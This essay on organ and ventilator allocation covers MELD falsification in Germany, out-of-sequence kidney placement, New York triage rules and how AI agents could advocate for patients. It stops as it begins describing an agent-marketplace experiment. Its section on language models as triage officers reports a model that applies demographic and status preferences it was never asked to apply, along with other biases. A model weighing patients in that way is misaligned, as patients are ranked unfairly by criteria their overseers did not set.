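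The 13 extra points could easily determine whether Maya gets a liver. Ritschl found in *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality* that the median score at transplant in Germany was 28 in 2015.

The United States has used a later version, MELD 3.0, since July 2023. It adds sodium, albumin (a blood protein) and the patient's sex, and caps creatinine at 3.0. If Maya's sodium and albumin are normal, the false report would still raise her score from 16 to 28, so the newer formula barely reduces the temptation to misreport.

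### The German liver scandal

Germany adopted the MELD score in 2006 to replace a system that relied more on doctors' judgment. The death rate on the waiting list has since fallen from about 20% to 10%, according to *Prognostic Abilities and Quality Assessment of Models*. But in 2012 it emerged that doctors at the university hospital in Göttingen had been falsifying data used to calculate the score.

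Inspectors then examined other hospitals. DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* reports that they found systematic and deliberate misstatements at Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and one of Munich's hospitals. Some involved laboratory results and others the need for dialysis. At Leipzig, 38 liver patients had moved up the list because of false data between 2010 and 2012. *The Silence of Organizations* (Zeier, 2021) reports that some German transplant hospitals manipulated the MELD variables and others did not.

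Urea results revealed the extent of the cheating. Failing kidneys leave both urea and creatinine in the blood, but New Matilda's *German Organ Racket Busted* reports that many Göttingen patients with supposed kidney problems had normal urea. Nobody had thought to falsify the urea results, presumably because urea isn't part of the formula.

The same article reports that the surgeon at the centre of the scandal had previously worked in Regensburg, where at least 23 patients wrongly received livers between 2004 and 2006. Most of that period came before MELD, so the formula did not create the problem. MELD may even have made the problem easier to detect, since a false blood value is easier to disprove than a doctor's opinion that a patient looks very ill.

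Prosecutors charged the former head of transplant surgery at Göttingen with attempted manslaughter and three counts of bodily harm leading to death. The Local's *Doctor acquitted in organ donation scandal* (2015) reports that they alleged a financial motive. Prosecutors asked for eight years in prison and a permanent ban from medicine, but the court acquitted the surgeon of all charges in May 2015, according to DW's *Organ transplant doctor acquitted* (2015). Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017.

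The law at the time had no specific offence of falsifying waiting-list data, so prosecutors had to treat the false entries as attempts to kill the patients who were moved down the list, which is hard to prove. If Maya wrongly gets a liver, the patient who should have had it may get the next one, which would otherwise have gone to a third patient, and so on. Someone at the end of this chain may die waiting, but nobody can say who, or whether that person would have survived the operation. The doctor may also have believed that everyone would get a liver in time. A criminal trial about one identifiable death is therefore a poor safeguard against this kind of harm.

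Germany changed the law in August 2013 so that anyone who deliberately records or reports false data to favour a patient on the waiting list faces up to two years in prison. Inspectors have checked every transplant program regularly since 2012. Doctors from several departments must also agree on decisions about the list, so that a surgeon can't enter data alone.

Organ donation also fell. Ritschl reports about 14 donors per million people each year from 2006 to 2011, but only 10.4 in 2015. Officials at the foundation that coordinates donation mainly blamed the scandal, although the foundation itself faced criticism for its conduct. If the officials were right, the false entries led fewer families to donate, and patients died as a result, including some at hospitals that had reported honestly.

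### When treatment sets priority

A doctor can also raise a patient's priority without entering false information. The National Academies explain that the United States ranks adults waiting for a heart in six statuses according to the treatments they need. The reasoning is that patients on more aggressive life support are usually sicker, but the patient's own doctor chooses the treatment.

In October 2018, new rules for heart transplants gave patients with a balloon pump, a device in the main artery that helps the heart move blood, priority over those receiving high doses of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer (2024), in *Rationing through Classification*, cite research showing that use of the pumps roughly tripled soon afterwards. Hospitals can also ask a review board for an exception, which gives a patient a higher status than the treatment alone would, and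 they relied on exceptions more after 2018.

Some of the extra pumps may have gone to patients who needed them. But the end of a rule for liver patients provides similar evidence. Until 2002, being in intensive care helped American liver patients move up the waiting list. When that rule ended, their admissions to intensive care fell by about half, which a sudden improvement in their health is unlikely to explain.

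The physician and researcher William Parker told Medical Xpress (2019) that hospitals have so much control over heart priority because the system relies on them to match treatment to illness. In his view, MELD leaves them much less discretion. Germany's experience shows that laboratory values also need checking, but a reported value can at least be checked against the true one.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant rules, uses the term "manipulation" for giving patients medically unnecessary treatment to gain priority. OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* (2018) notes that doctors largely defend the practice as acting for their patients. That defence is weak. Putting a patient on a pump, for example, in effect tells the allocator that the patient is very ill, which is misleading if the patient would not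 otherwise need it, and it exposes the patient to complications.

### Why a hospital with many patients may cheat less

Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer study how much priority an allocator should give to treated patients when some patients might take the treatment just to gain priority. In their model, only sicker patients benefit from treatment while they wait. The allocator sees who had the treatment but not who needed it. It reserves some organs for treated patients and gives the rest to untreated ones, choosing by lottery within each group.

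Suppose there are 60 hearts for 100 sicker and 100 healthier patients. A transplant is worth 10 to anyone. Without a transplant, a sicker patient's outcome is worth 2 on a pump and 0 off it, while a healthier patient's is worth 4 on a pump and 5 off it. The model then gives these results:

| Hearts reserved for pump patients | Who chooses treatment | Healthier patients on pumps | Hearts for sicker patients |
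|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A separate doctor for each patient | 100 | 30 |
| 45 | A separate doctor for each patient | 30 | 35 |
| 36 | A separate doctor for each patient | 0 | 36 |
| 45 | Three hospitals, each with a third of the patients | 0 | 45 |

Reserving every heart for pump patients defeats its purpose because it gives healthier patients a reason to go on pumps. Without a pump, a healthier patient has no chance of a heart and an outcome worth 5. With everyone on pumps, that patient has a 30% chance of a heart and an average outcome worth 5.8. All 200 patients therefore end up on pumps, and the sicker patients get half the hearts, just as they would if the allocator ignored treatment.

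Reserving 36 hearts works better because a healthier patient no longer gains by taking a pump. With three hospitals, the allocator can reserve 45. A hospital that puts a healthier patient on a pump worsens the odds of its own sicker patients, which gives it a reason to hold back that a doctor with only one patient doesn't have.

Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer cite some evidence for this effect from a 2018 study by Parker and colleagues, which found that overtreatment of heart patients was more common where more hospitals competed for the same organs. When there are few hospitals, the model also has a stranger outcome in which they treat healthier patients and leave sicker ones untreated. In the researchers' computations, this is the best available outcome only in some cases where little is at stake and organs are relatively plentiful.

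The lesson is almost the reverse of the one from kidney exchange, where hospitals had a reason to withhold pairs only because they represented several patients. Personal AI agents each act for one principal, so they resemble the separate doctors in the table. If agents could influence treatment, the allocator would have to give treatment less weight in setting priority, which would hurt the patients who really need the treatment.

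### When the allocator skips the list

Honest data help only if the allocator follows its own ranking. In spring 2024, Marcus Edsall-Parr, a teenager who had waited nearly ten years for a kidney, was first in line for one in excellent condition, but it went to a man 3,557 places further down the list.

A hospital in Illinois had first claim on the kidney for a multi-organ transplant, but then cancelled the operation. Under the rules, Marcus should have been next. His surgeon had already phoned the hospital and the procurement organization and offered to collect the kidney in person. Instead, the organization let the Illinois hospital give the kidney to another of its own patients. The kidney had been outside the donor's body for ten hours, and kidneys can last up to 48 hours on a pump.

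An open offer invites a hospital to choose any of its patients for an organ, and it is the usual way of allocating organs out of sequence. Organizations once skipped patients in about 2% of cases, but in 2024 they did so for nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the share for livers rose from 5% in 2019 to 18% in 2024.

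The rates have since fallen somewhat. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) reports that the kidney rate fell from 20.2% in the year to October 2024 to 16.8% in the following year. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant system, gives the most recent figures across organs in its *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, which covers December 2024 to November 2025. The median procurement organization allocated 15.5% of organs out of sequence. The rates were 18.5% for kidneys, 16.1% for livers, 10.7% for lungs and 4.9% for hearts.

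Several pressures led to this. In 2020, regulators moved to grade procurement organizations on how many organs they placed and to drop the worst performers starting in 2026. Hospitals, which are held accountable for how many patients survive the first year after a transplant, kept refusing risky organs. Open offers are quick and require fewer staff. One organization in St. Louis required them once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, then lowered the threshold to eight hours and later to six.

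Hospitals now compete for these offers. One doctor told the Times that his boss had visited every procurement organization on the East Coast, and at least 16 hospitals had private lists of patients to call when an open offer came. An allocator that stops following its rule should expect this, because a hospital that can't move a patient up the official list can still help that patient by befriending the people who bypass the list.

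### Does skipping save organs?

The procurement organizations argue that they skip patients to stop organs from going to waste. Their association, AOPO, points out that 8,570 recovered kidneys went unused in 2023 after more than 26 million offers to hospitals, or over 3,000 offers per kidney. If a kidney is deteriorating while doctor after doctor refuses it, giving it to the 500th patient is better than throwing it away.

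*Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys* (2026) provides some support. Guan, Studnia and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance that a donor's kidneys would go unused, based on the donor's medical details and how many hospitals had refused the kidneys by the time of recovery. The average estimate was 22% for donors whose kidneys were allocated in list order, 40% for those with at least one kidney allocated out of sequence, and 72% for those whose kidneys went unused. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* likewise found that a third of out-of-sequence kidneys had first been refused at least 100 times.

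These kidneys were harder to place on average, but many would probably have gone to a patient in the normal way. The model may understate the danger because it was trained on data from a period when organizations were already rescuing some kidneys. The data also don't record failed attempts at out-of-sequence placement, so nobody can work out how often the practice succeeds.

*Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) is less favourable to the organizations. It compares two kidneys from the same donor, the first of which followed the list while the second did not. Organizations typically left the list for the second kidney at position 393 in 2020, but at position 28 by 2024. Nearly 86% of the out-of-sequence kidneys went to a different hospital from the first, and they travelled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99. Their recipients were more likely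 to have private insurance and less likely to have started dialysis.

Two kidneys from one donor may differ in quality. One may be damaged, or the first hospital may have chosen the better one. But Yu says the recorded reasons for refusal did not mostly concern the donor or the organ. It is hard to believe that a kidney needed rescuing after 27 patients when the donor's other kidney was accepted through the ordinary list.

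The wider figures also do little to support the defence. Henson and colleagues found no correlation between how often procurement organizations skipped liver patients and how many organs they obtained per donor. In the study by He and colleagues, the share of donated kidneys that surgeons used rose while skipping fell, for example from 69.6% to 72.0% among donors without hepatitis C, so there was no visible surge in waste. That doesn't prove that skipping was useless, because the government changed how it scored kidneys at the start of the period and tightened oversight during it.

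A rescue route is still worth having. It should start at a point the allocator sets in advance, such as a given number of refusals or a high predicted risk of waste, and then follow a ranking of patients who have agreed to accept such organs. Guan and colleagues found that early refusals predicted waste better than a biopsy did, so the allocator could identify many of these kidneys early. Marcus's kidney would not have qualified, because it was in excellent condition and the first patient's surgeon wanted it.

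The government has been moving slowly in this direction. In February 2025 it ordered the transplant network to produce a plan for dealing with out-of-sequence allocation, and in August it launched a public dashboard that tracks it. HRSA also paused work on a new ranking system until the network had dealt with the problem, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review*. By April 2026, a network committee had drafted criteria for an expedited kidney route and a standard definition of an offer that requires an electronic record, according to OPTN's (2026) summary of its board meeting. Several other parts of the plan were unfinished or on hold.

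### What an agent may do for a patient on the list

Maya's agent can do a lot for her without cheating anyone. It can check that her hospital has completed the tests it needs and renews her blood results on time. If someone has typed her INR as 1.0 instead of 1.5, her score is 11 instead of 15, and the agent should help her get the error corrected. The correction might move her ahead of other patients, but only to the position the allocator intended.

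The agent should treat errors in her favour the same way. If agents corrected only the errors that hurt their principals, patients with agents would be ranked too high on average, even if the agents never lied. If the hospital has mistakenly entered Maya's creatinine as 2.0, giving her a score of 22, the agent should tell her about the mistake, encourage her to report it and refuse to repeat the wrong figure in anything it sends. She may well be unhappy about this, which is a real drawback of having an honest agent.

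American patients may also join the list at a second hospital. A kidney specialist told ABC News that one large study found a 16-fold difference between hospitals in how quickly kidney patients got transplants. An agent can compare hospitals' waiting times, survival rates and travel costs, and help Maya apply. European countries forbid listing at two hospitals, and agents there should follow that rule. The American rule favours people who can afford to travel, but it is open to everyone on the same terms, and Maya does no wrong by using it. Any change to the rule should come from the allocator.

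It also helps to ask Maya's hospital which livers it has refused on her behalf, and why. If it has been too cautious, she may get a liver that would otherwise go to waste, without taking one from another patient. She can also tell the hospital that she would accept a riskier liver, if her doctors think that is sensible.

The agent must not help invent dialysis sessions, hide an improvement in her health or time a blood test to catch an unusually bad result. It should not press for treatment that she doesn't need, and a fairly simple test is whether her doctors would recommend the treatment if it had no effect on her place in line. It also should not ask a procurement organization to skip the people ahead of her. Marcus's surgeon was right to phone about the kidney because Marcus was already entitled to it under the rules.

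### Checking the entries

The German case suggests checking each reported fact against other evidence that the reporter didn't think to change. A report that a patient is on dialysis should match the patient's urea level, the hospital's bills and the dialysis machine's log. Better still, laboratories could send results directly to the allocator, so that neither a doctor nor an agent can alter them on the way.

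Random audits work well against hospitals because hospitals list so many patients. Suppose an inspector checks a tenth of all records and always recognizes a false one. A hospital that falsifies 38 records, as many as at Leipzig, has only about a 2% chance of escaping detection, but somebody who falsifies a single patient's record escapes 90% of the time. If personal agents ever submit medical facts, auditors should look at all the entries from one company's agents together, as they would for a hospital, because a model that exaggerates for one patient probably does so for others too.

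Auditing treatments is harder because the entries are accurate. An inspector can compare how often hospitals use balloon pumps on patients with similar blood pressure and heart function, and ask the outliers to explain their rates. A sudden change in use after a new rule is also a warning sign, although the rule itself may need correcting.

The audits must cover the allocator as well. Some procurement workers told the Times that they always gave "time constraints" as the reason for skipping patients, even when this was false. HRSA (2025) reports that when a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient, the procurement organization typically changes the first patient's recorded "yes" to a "no". An auditor reading that record would conclude that the first patient's doctors had turned the organ down. The system should keep the original answer along with every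 later change, and show both to the patient.

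## Ventilator triage: separating the advocate from the decision

Doctors can move their own patients up an organ waiting list because they supply the facts that set priority. New York's plan for ventilator shortages addresses part of this problem. The treating doctor still speaks for the patient, but a triage officer or committee that never meets the patient decides who gets a ventilator. The advocates in this plan are doctors and relatives, not AI agents.

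The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law set out the plan in its *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), which hospitals may choose to follow in an influenza pandemic. The task force estimated that a pandemic like that of 1918 would leave the state 15,783 ventilators short in the worst week, though it thought its method probably exaggerated the need. It aimed to save the most lives, and counted only whether a patient would survive the present illness, not how long they might live afterwards. It therefore rejected allocating ventilators first come, first served, giving health workers priority, and refusing treatment because of old age.

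### How New York's rules work

The treating doctor first checks for conditions that would kill the patient almost at once even with full treatment, such as a cardiac arrest that doesn't respond to standard measures. A longer list in a 2007 draft included dialysis. The task force removed it because dialysis does not predict death in the short term, according to Han and Koch (2020) in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*.

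The doctor then works out the patient's Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which gives 0 to 4 points each for blood oxygen, clotting, liver function, blood pressure, consciousness and kidney function. A higher total means more organs are failing. The triage officer uses the score to give the patient a colour.

| Colour | First assessment | Access to a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Red | SOFA of 7 or less, or failure of a single organ | First |
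| Yellow | SOFA of 8 to 11 | After all red patients |
| Blue | SOFA above 11, or an excluding condition | None during the shortage |
| Green | No significant organ failure, or no need for a ventilator | Not needed |

If there are more red patients than ventilators, a lottery decides who gets one. The officer may not prefer a patient with a score of 5 to one with a score of 6, because the task force did not think such a small difference meant a better chance of survival. But a child goes before an adult when their chances of survival are equal.

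A patient gets a ventilator on a trial basis and has to keep improving. The doctor recalculates the score after 48 hours, after 120 hours and every 48 hours from then on. Suppose a man arrives with a score of 5, three points for low blood oxygen and two for weak kidneys. He is classed as red and gets a ventilator. If his score is still 5 after 48 hours, he becomes yellow, and if it is still 5 after 120 hours, blue. He is no sicker than when he arrived, but he can now lose the ventilator to a new patient who also scores 5.

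A patient on a ventilator loses it only if a red patient is waiting. In that case, the officer draws lots among the blue patients whose assessments are due, or among the yellow ones if there are no blue patients. Red patients always keep their ventilators.

### Why the treating doctor does not decide

The main reason for having a triage officer is that a doctor can't be fully committed to one patient while also deciding whether that patient should give up a ventilator for another. With the roles separate, the doctor can argue for the patient without reservation. The officer also knows how many ventilators are free across the hospital and can apply the rules the same way to everyone. The task force hoped the arrangement would reduce stress for both of them.

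Each hospital assigns triage decisions to either a single officer or a committee. An officer can act faster and more consistently but may burn out, and some small hospitals have no intensive care specialist to do the job. A committee spreads the strain across its members but needs more staff and a way to settle disagreements. Either way, the hospital should try to keep patients' identities from the people who decide.

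The American Medical Association (AMA) addresses the same conflict in its code of ethics. Its current opinion on scarce resources states that doctors' primary obligation is to promote their patients' well-being, and that allocation policies can interfere with this. The AMA asks doctors to help develop fair policies and says that patients who are refused a resource should get an explanation. The opinion does not specify who should decide in a particular case.

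The AMA accepts more criteria than New York does. Besides urgency and the likelihood of benefit, it lets an allocator consider how long the benefit will last and how much the patient's quality of life will change. New York's task force thought such judgments left too much room for bias. Both reject social worth as a criterion. When patients don't differ substantially, the AMA asks for an objective and transparent way to choose among them, and New York's lottery would qualify.

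Separating the roles does not stop a doctor from misreporting, since the officer relies on the doctor's data. A ventilator patient gains by looking healthier, the reverse of the incentive in the German liver scandal. The doctor may not even have to lie, because hospitals commonly count a missing test result as normal, so not ordering a test can keep a patient's score down.

In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) applied the rules to the records of 674 patients on ventilators in one New York hospital system in spring 2020. Of the patients who counted as red when they went on a ventilator, 31% lacked at least three of the six parts of the score. Only 20% of those patients survived, compared with 40% of all red patients. Staff were overwhelmed, so the gaps don't show that anyone withheld results. But an allocator that treats missing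 results as good gives advocates a reason not to look for results that could count against their patients.

### Appeals

The task force considered letting patients and families appeal any decision before it took effect. This would protect patients best, but it might produce so many appeals that others died waiting for the outcome. Reviewing decisions only afterwards would be quicker but would come too late for a patient who had lost a ventilator by mistake.

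It recommended both immediate appeals and periodic reviews. A patient can appeal immediately over a procedural or technical error, for example if the officer overlooked a clinical criterion. A family that just thinks the rules are wrong can't use an immediate appeal to change the result. The periodic reviews cover all decisions, to check that the hospital is following the rules and to improve later decisions.

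### Two ventilators and four patients

In spring 2020, two frameworks in leading medical journals proposed different ways to ration ventilators. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues gave the most weight to saving lives and years of life. They also recommended priority for health workers and others essential to the pandemic response, and random selection among patients with similar prospects. Douglas White and Bernard Lo combined several considerations in one score, which started from SOFA, a measure of organ failure, and added points for diseases that shorten life. They did not exclude any group of patients outright.

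*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania protocol similar to White and Lo's. The protocol adds four points for conditions such as severe Alzheimer's disease, which lowers the patient's priority. New York would ignore the same diagnosis unless it affected the patient's chance of surviving the present illness.

With a single score, somebody has to decide how values compare, for instance how many SOFA points being a nurse is worth. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez proposed reserve systems to avoid this. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), the work on ventilators began by looking at how hospitals put ethical principles into practice. In the basic method, described in *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021), the allocator divides the ventilators into categories and ranks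 patients separately for each category.

Suppose a hospital has two ventilators and four patients. Dina's SOFA score is 3, Emil's is 5, Farah's is 6 and Gus's is 9. With a ventilator, their chances of survival are 65%, 60%, 55% and 40%, and without one all four will die. Gus is a nurse at the hospital and caught the disease there. The table gives each patient's chance of getting a ventilator under three rules.

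| Rule | Dina | Emil | Farah | Gus | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score first | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.25 |
| New York's colours, with a lottery for ties | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% | 1.20 |
| One ventilator reserved for hospital staff, the other under New York's rule | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 1.00 |

Ranking by exact score saves slightly more people than the lottery here, but only because the example assumes that small differences in the score are meaningful. If Dina, Emil and Farah each had a 60% chance, the first two rules would do equally well, and the lottery would be fairer to Farah.

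Reserving a ventilator for staff saves 0.2 fewer lives on average. That might be worthwhile if Gus would soon be back at work saving others, but according to one of the protocols that Walsh and colleagues quote, a critically ill health worker may not recover in time to help. A hospital could still think it owes something to people who take risks for its patients, and a reserve at least makes the expected loss of life from that choice visible.

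The order in which the hospital assigns the ventilators can also change who gets one. Suppose Dina also works there, and each ventilator goes to the eligible patient with the lowest score. If the hospital assigns the reserved ventilator first, Dina gets it and Emil gets the open one, so the same two patients get ventilators as if there were no reserve. If it assigns the open one first, Dina gets that and Gus gets the reserved one. A hospital that announces a reserve but not the order therefore hasn't settled whether Emil or Gus gets a ventilator.

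### How well the scores predict survival

SOFA was designed to monitor intensive care patients with sepsis, not to predict who would survive. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested it on 7,660 critically ill adults, 90% of whom had Covid, at 22 Midwestern hospitals. They measured how often a score gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the ten hospitals they used to check their results, New York's three SOFA bands scored 0.51 and the full SOFA score 0.54. Adding the patient's age raised this to 0.62.

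Without age, the score was badly wrong for the youngest and oldest patients. It predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but 5% did. For those over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% died.

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) simulates how such differences affect the number of lives saved. The simulation used 3,707 hospital admissions in the Rochester area of New York State and assumed one ventilator for every two patients.

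| Rule | Lives saved per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 |
| Colorado's 2020 rule: SOFA, other illnesses and age | 26.3 |
| Exact SOFA score | 16.7 |
| New York's SOFA bands | 13.1 |
| Maryland's rule: SOFA bands and severe illness | 8.5 |

New York's bands did only slightly better than a pure lottery. One reason is that 86% of the patients scored 7 or less, so the rule had to draw lots among most of them. Maryland's rule added points for severe illness to account for longer-term survival, but it saved fewer lives than New York's and almost the same number of years of life.

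Ignoring age led to about 16 more deaths per 1,000 patients in this simulation. That is a serious loss, but the age rule would leave many older people with no chance of getting a ventilator, including some who would have recovered with one. New York's task force considered this discriminatory. Hermsen and colleagues report that many states removed age from their rules because of guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights, and argue that states should consider age again.

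Herington and colleagues left out the reassessments, which are the weakest part of New York's plan. In the 2023 simulation by Walsh and colleagues, about 164 patients were refused a ventilator or lost one during a 15-day shortage, nearly all of them at a reassessment. In reality, these patients kept their ventilators, and 44.4% survived. Only 34.8% of the new patients who received a reallocated ventilator survived. The difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06), but under a rule meant to save the most lives, the new patients should have had a clearly higher survival rate.

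The problem mostly affected patients like the man whose score stayed at 5. Nearly half of those who lost out had been on a ventilator for at least a week and had either a score of 8 to 11 or a lower one that was not improving. About 61% of these patients survived in reality. New York's rules put them in the same blue group as patients with scores above 11, and a lottery decided among the whole group.

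Walsh and colleagues tried dividing the blue group by severity. More patients were then denied a ventilator, about 188, but only 25.3% of them would have survived. The number of likely survivors denied one fell from about 73 to 47. This version still needs testing on other hospitals' patients, because the researchers designed and tested it on the same records.

### Race, disability and the revisions that followed

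A score can be unfair to a group even if it doesn't use group membership as an input. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) studied 95,549 intensive care patients in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* and found that Black patients died less often than White patients with the same SOFA score. A rule based on the score would therefore give Black patients too little priority. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 patients in which SOFA and two other scores overestimated the risk of death for both Black and Hispanic patients.

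SOFA's use of creatinine to measure kidney function may be part of the explanation. In 2021, Colorado reduced creatinine's effect on its version of the score.

The simulations of New York's rules are more reassuring. Neither Walsh and colleagues nor Herington and colleagues found that the rules worsened racial disparities. The wide bands may help, because an extra point often leaves a patient in the same colour. But Walsh and colleagues did not know the race of about a third of their patients, so their result is less certain.

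Disabled people also objected to the rules. Mills, in *Vent*, quotes the activist Stacey Park Milbern, who used a ventilator and described how frightening the reports of rationing were. New York's rules let long-term ventilator users keep their ventilators at home or in a care facility, but apply the same triage to them as to everyone else if they go to a hospital. Han and Koch acknowledge that fear of losing their ventilators may deter these people from seeking hospital care.

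In April 2020, the civil liberties group NYCLU (2020) published a complaint that the guidelines broke federal disability law. It argued that they would disqualify many disabled people because of underlying conditions that can worsen symptoms and slow recovery. Slow recovery matters especially at the reassessments, where it looks the same as no recovery. Alabama withdrew its own ventilator rules during a federal civil rights review, according to Hinshaw's *Picking and Choosing COVID-19 Patients*.

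Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020) found published ventilator guidance for only 26 US states (*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*). Hospitals almost never had to use these rules formally. Walsh and colleagues mention a single case of ventilator rationing in New York City in spring 2020. None of the 22 hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied ran out of ventilators or activated crisis rules. Evidence about the rules therefore comes almost entirely from simulations, which usually assume that anyone refused a ventilator dies. There is even less evidence on how well triage officers and appeals would work under pressure.

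### Language models as triage officers

Tests from 2025 and 2026 give several reasons not to use a language model as the triage officer, though a hospital short of staff might consider it because a model has no patients of its own and doesn't get tired.

*Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2025) tested six models on 87 cases from materials that teach medical staff how to sort casualties after a disaster. All but one model consistently beat random guessing. Instructions to follow a particular ethical theory either made no difference or lowered the models' accuracy. Adversarial instructions, such as one casting the model as a doctor's assistant, also led to more mistakes. The commercial models mostly erred by giving patients too high a priority, which defeats the purpose of triage if it happens to many patients. The models tested, which included GPT-4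 and Claude 3, were already old in 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) reports a larger test of a later model, in which a version of GPT-5 made 30,618 choices between two patients. The patients competed for resources such as specialist appointments and places in a home monitoring program, not ventilators. The instructions stated that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit.

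| Difference between otherwise equal patients | Change from a 50% chance of selection |
|---|---|
| Indigenous instead of White | +30.7 percentage points |
| Black instead of White | +16.3 |
| High-status job instead of hourly or service work | −19.5 |
| Friend of the institution's leaders instead of no connection | −19.4 |
| Major donor instead of non-donor | −18.0 |

The model also chose the patient described first 76.6% of the time, which is not a defensible principle for triage. Some people might defend the preference for disadvantaged groups, but the model applied it without being asked, and its output didn't show how much weight the preference carried. A hospital that wants such a preference can create a reserve of ventilators for those groups and publish its size.

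If a model like this allocated appointments, a patient's agent could help the patient by leaving out a prestigious job or getting its message read first. New York's rules leave little room for such tactics, because the officer sees only clinical data and a lottery decides among patients with equal priority.

*From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) reports bias in language models that sort emergency patients. According to *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models give too much weight to the patient's initial complaint when they receive information in stages. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, a recent review of language models in intensive care, would limit their use in triage to supervised research or pilot projects.

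An ordinary program can apply New York's rules without a language model. It only has to add up six numbers, assign a colour and draw lots, and anyone can check its work. A language model would be more useful for finding missing test results in a patient's records, with a nurse or doctor confirming what it finds.

### What a patient's agent could properly do

An AI agent could start helping before its principal becomes ill. Boston University's *POV* urges everyone to name a trusted friend or relative to make medical decisions for them if they become unable to. The agent can remind its principal to do this and keep the document naming that person where the hospital will find it. The named person, not the agent, should make any decision to refuse a ventilator.

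At the hospital, the agent can make sure staff understand the patient's wishes. For example, a do-not-resuscitate order applies only if the patient's heart stops. Under New York's rules it isn't a refusal of a ventilator, though an exhausted doctor might read it as one.

Correcting the record could matter even more. SOFA measures consciousness partly by whether a patient speaks. A fully alert woman who has never been able to speak would get only 11 of the 15 points on the coma scale that SOFA uses, which adds 2 points to her SOFA score. If the rest of her score is 6, she is yellow instead of red because of a lifelong disability unrelated to her present illness. A triage officer who never meets her may not realise this, so her agent should ask the treating doctor to explain it.

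The agent should also report errors that favour its principal, and it should never discourage a test because the result might be bad. It should not contact the triage officer directly or mention the patient's job, children or standing in the community. The officer is not supposed to know these details, and passing them on would undo the separation that protects other patients.

If the patient is refused a ventilator, the agent can explain the decision to the family. They will want to know the patient's score, when the next assessment is and what other care the patient will get. Doctors owe them this explanation, but may have little time for it in a crisis.

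The agent can then check for grounds to appeal. It should appeal if it finds a specific error that could change the result, such as another patient's blood test in the file, but not merely to gain time. In the 2023 simulation, up to 29 patients in one hospital system were refused or lost a ventilator on a single day. If every family's agent appealed and each appeal took 20 minutes, the reviewers would need almost ten hours, and the patients waiting for those ventilators might not live that long. The task force already worried that doctors would feel bound to challenge every decision, and agents could do so with much less effort.

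### The same advocate for everyone, or each family's own

A hospital could give every patient the same AI advocate, or it could let families bring their own. The best argument for a common advocate is that many patients arrive unconscious and alone. Suppose a tenth of records contain an error that lowers a patient's priority. If families' agents get 90% of these errors corrected, and staff correct only 30% for patients without an agent, then 1% of patients with an agent and 7% of those without one will still have too low a priority. The number of ventilators is fixed, so each correction for a patient with an agent can also move a patient whose own error nobody has found further down the list.

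But a family's agent may have information that the hospital lacks, such as that the patient has never spoken. It is also independent of the hospital, and relatives may reasonably distrust an advocate that belongs to the institution refusing the ventilator. And if the hospital uses one advocate for all patients and it misreads a certain kind of record, it will repeat the error for every patient with such a record, and nobody will be in a position to notice.

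The fairest arrangement is probably to give everyone the common advocate and let families' agents send it facts and check its work. It would put all corrections into the same form, so a well-written message would have no advantage over a plain one. An office separate from the triage committee should run the advocate, preferably on a different model from any that the committee uses. Families should still be able to take a specific error to the appeals reviewers if the common advocate does not pass it on. Otherwise, a patient could go without a ventilator because of one program's mistake, and the relatives who had spotted it would have no way to object.

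## An agent marketplace: what happens when some people have better agents

A hospital can give all its patients the same AI advocate, but elsewhere people will mostly bring their own agents, and some agents will be better than others. Anthropic tested the effect of such differences for a week in December 2025 by letting Claude buy and sell belongings for Anthropic employees. In two of four parallel versions of the market, it secretly gave some employees a weaker model. The representatives were AI agents, unlike the doctors and hospitals in the transplant and ventilator cases.

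### How Project Deal worked

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment, for which 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, and afterwards Anthropic paid them that amount, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent, as a gift card.

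The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service. A program picked agents at random, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language and never consulted the people they represented.

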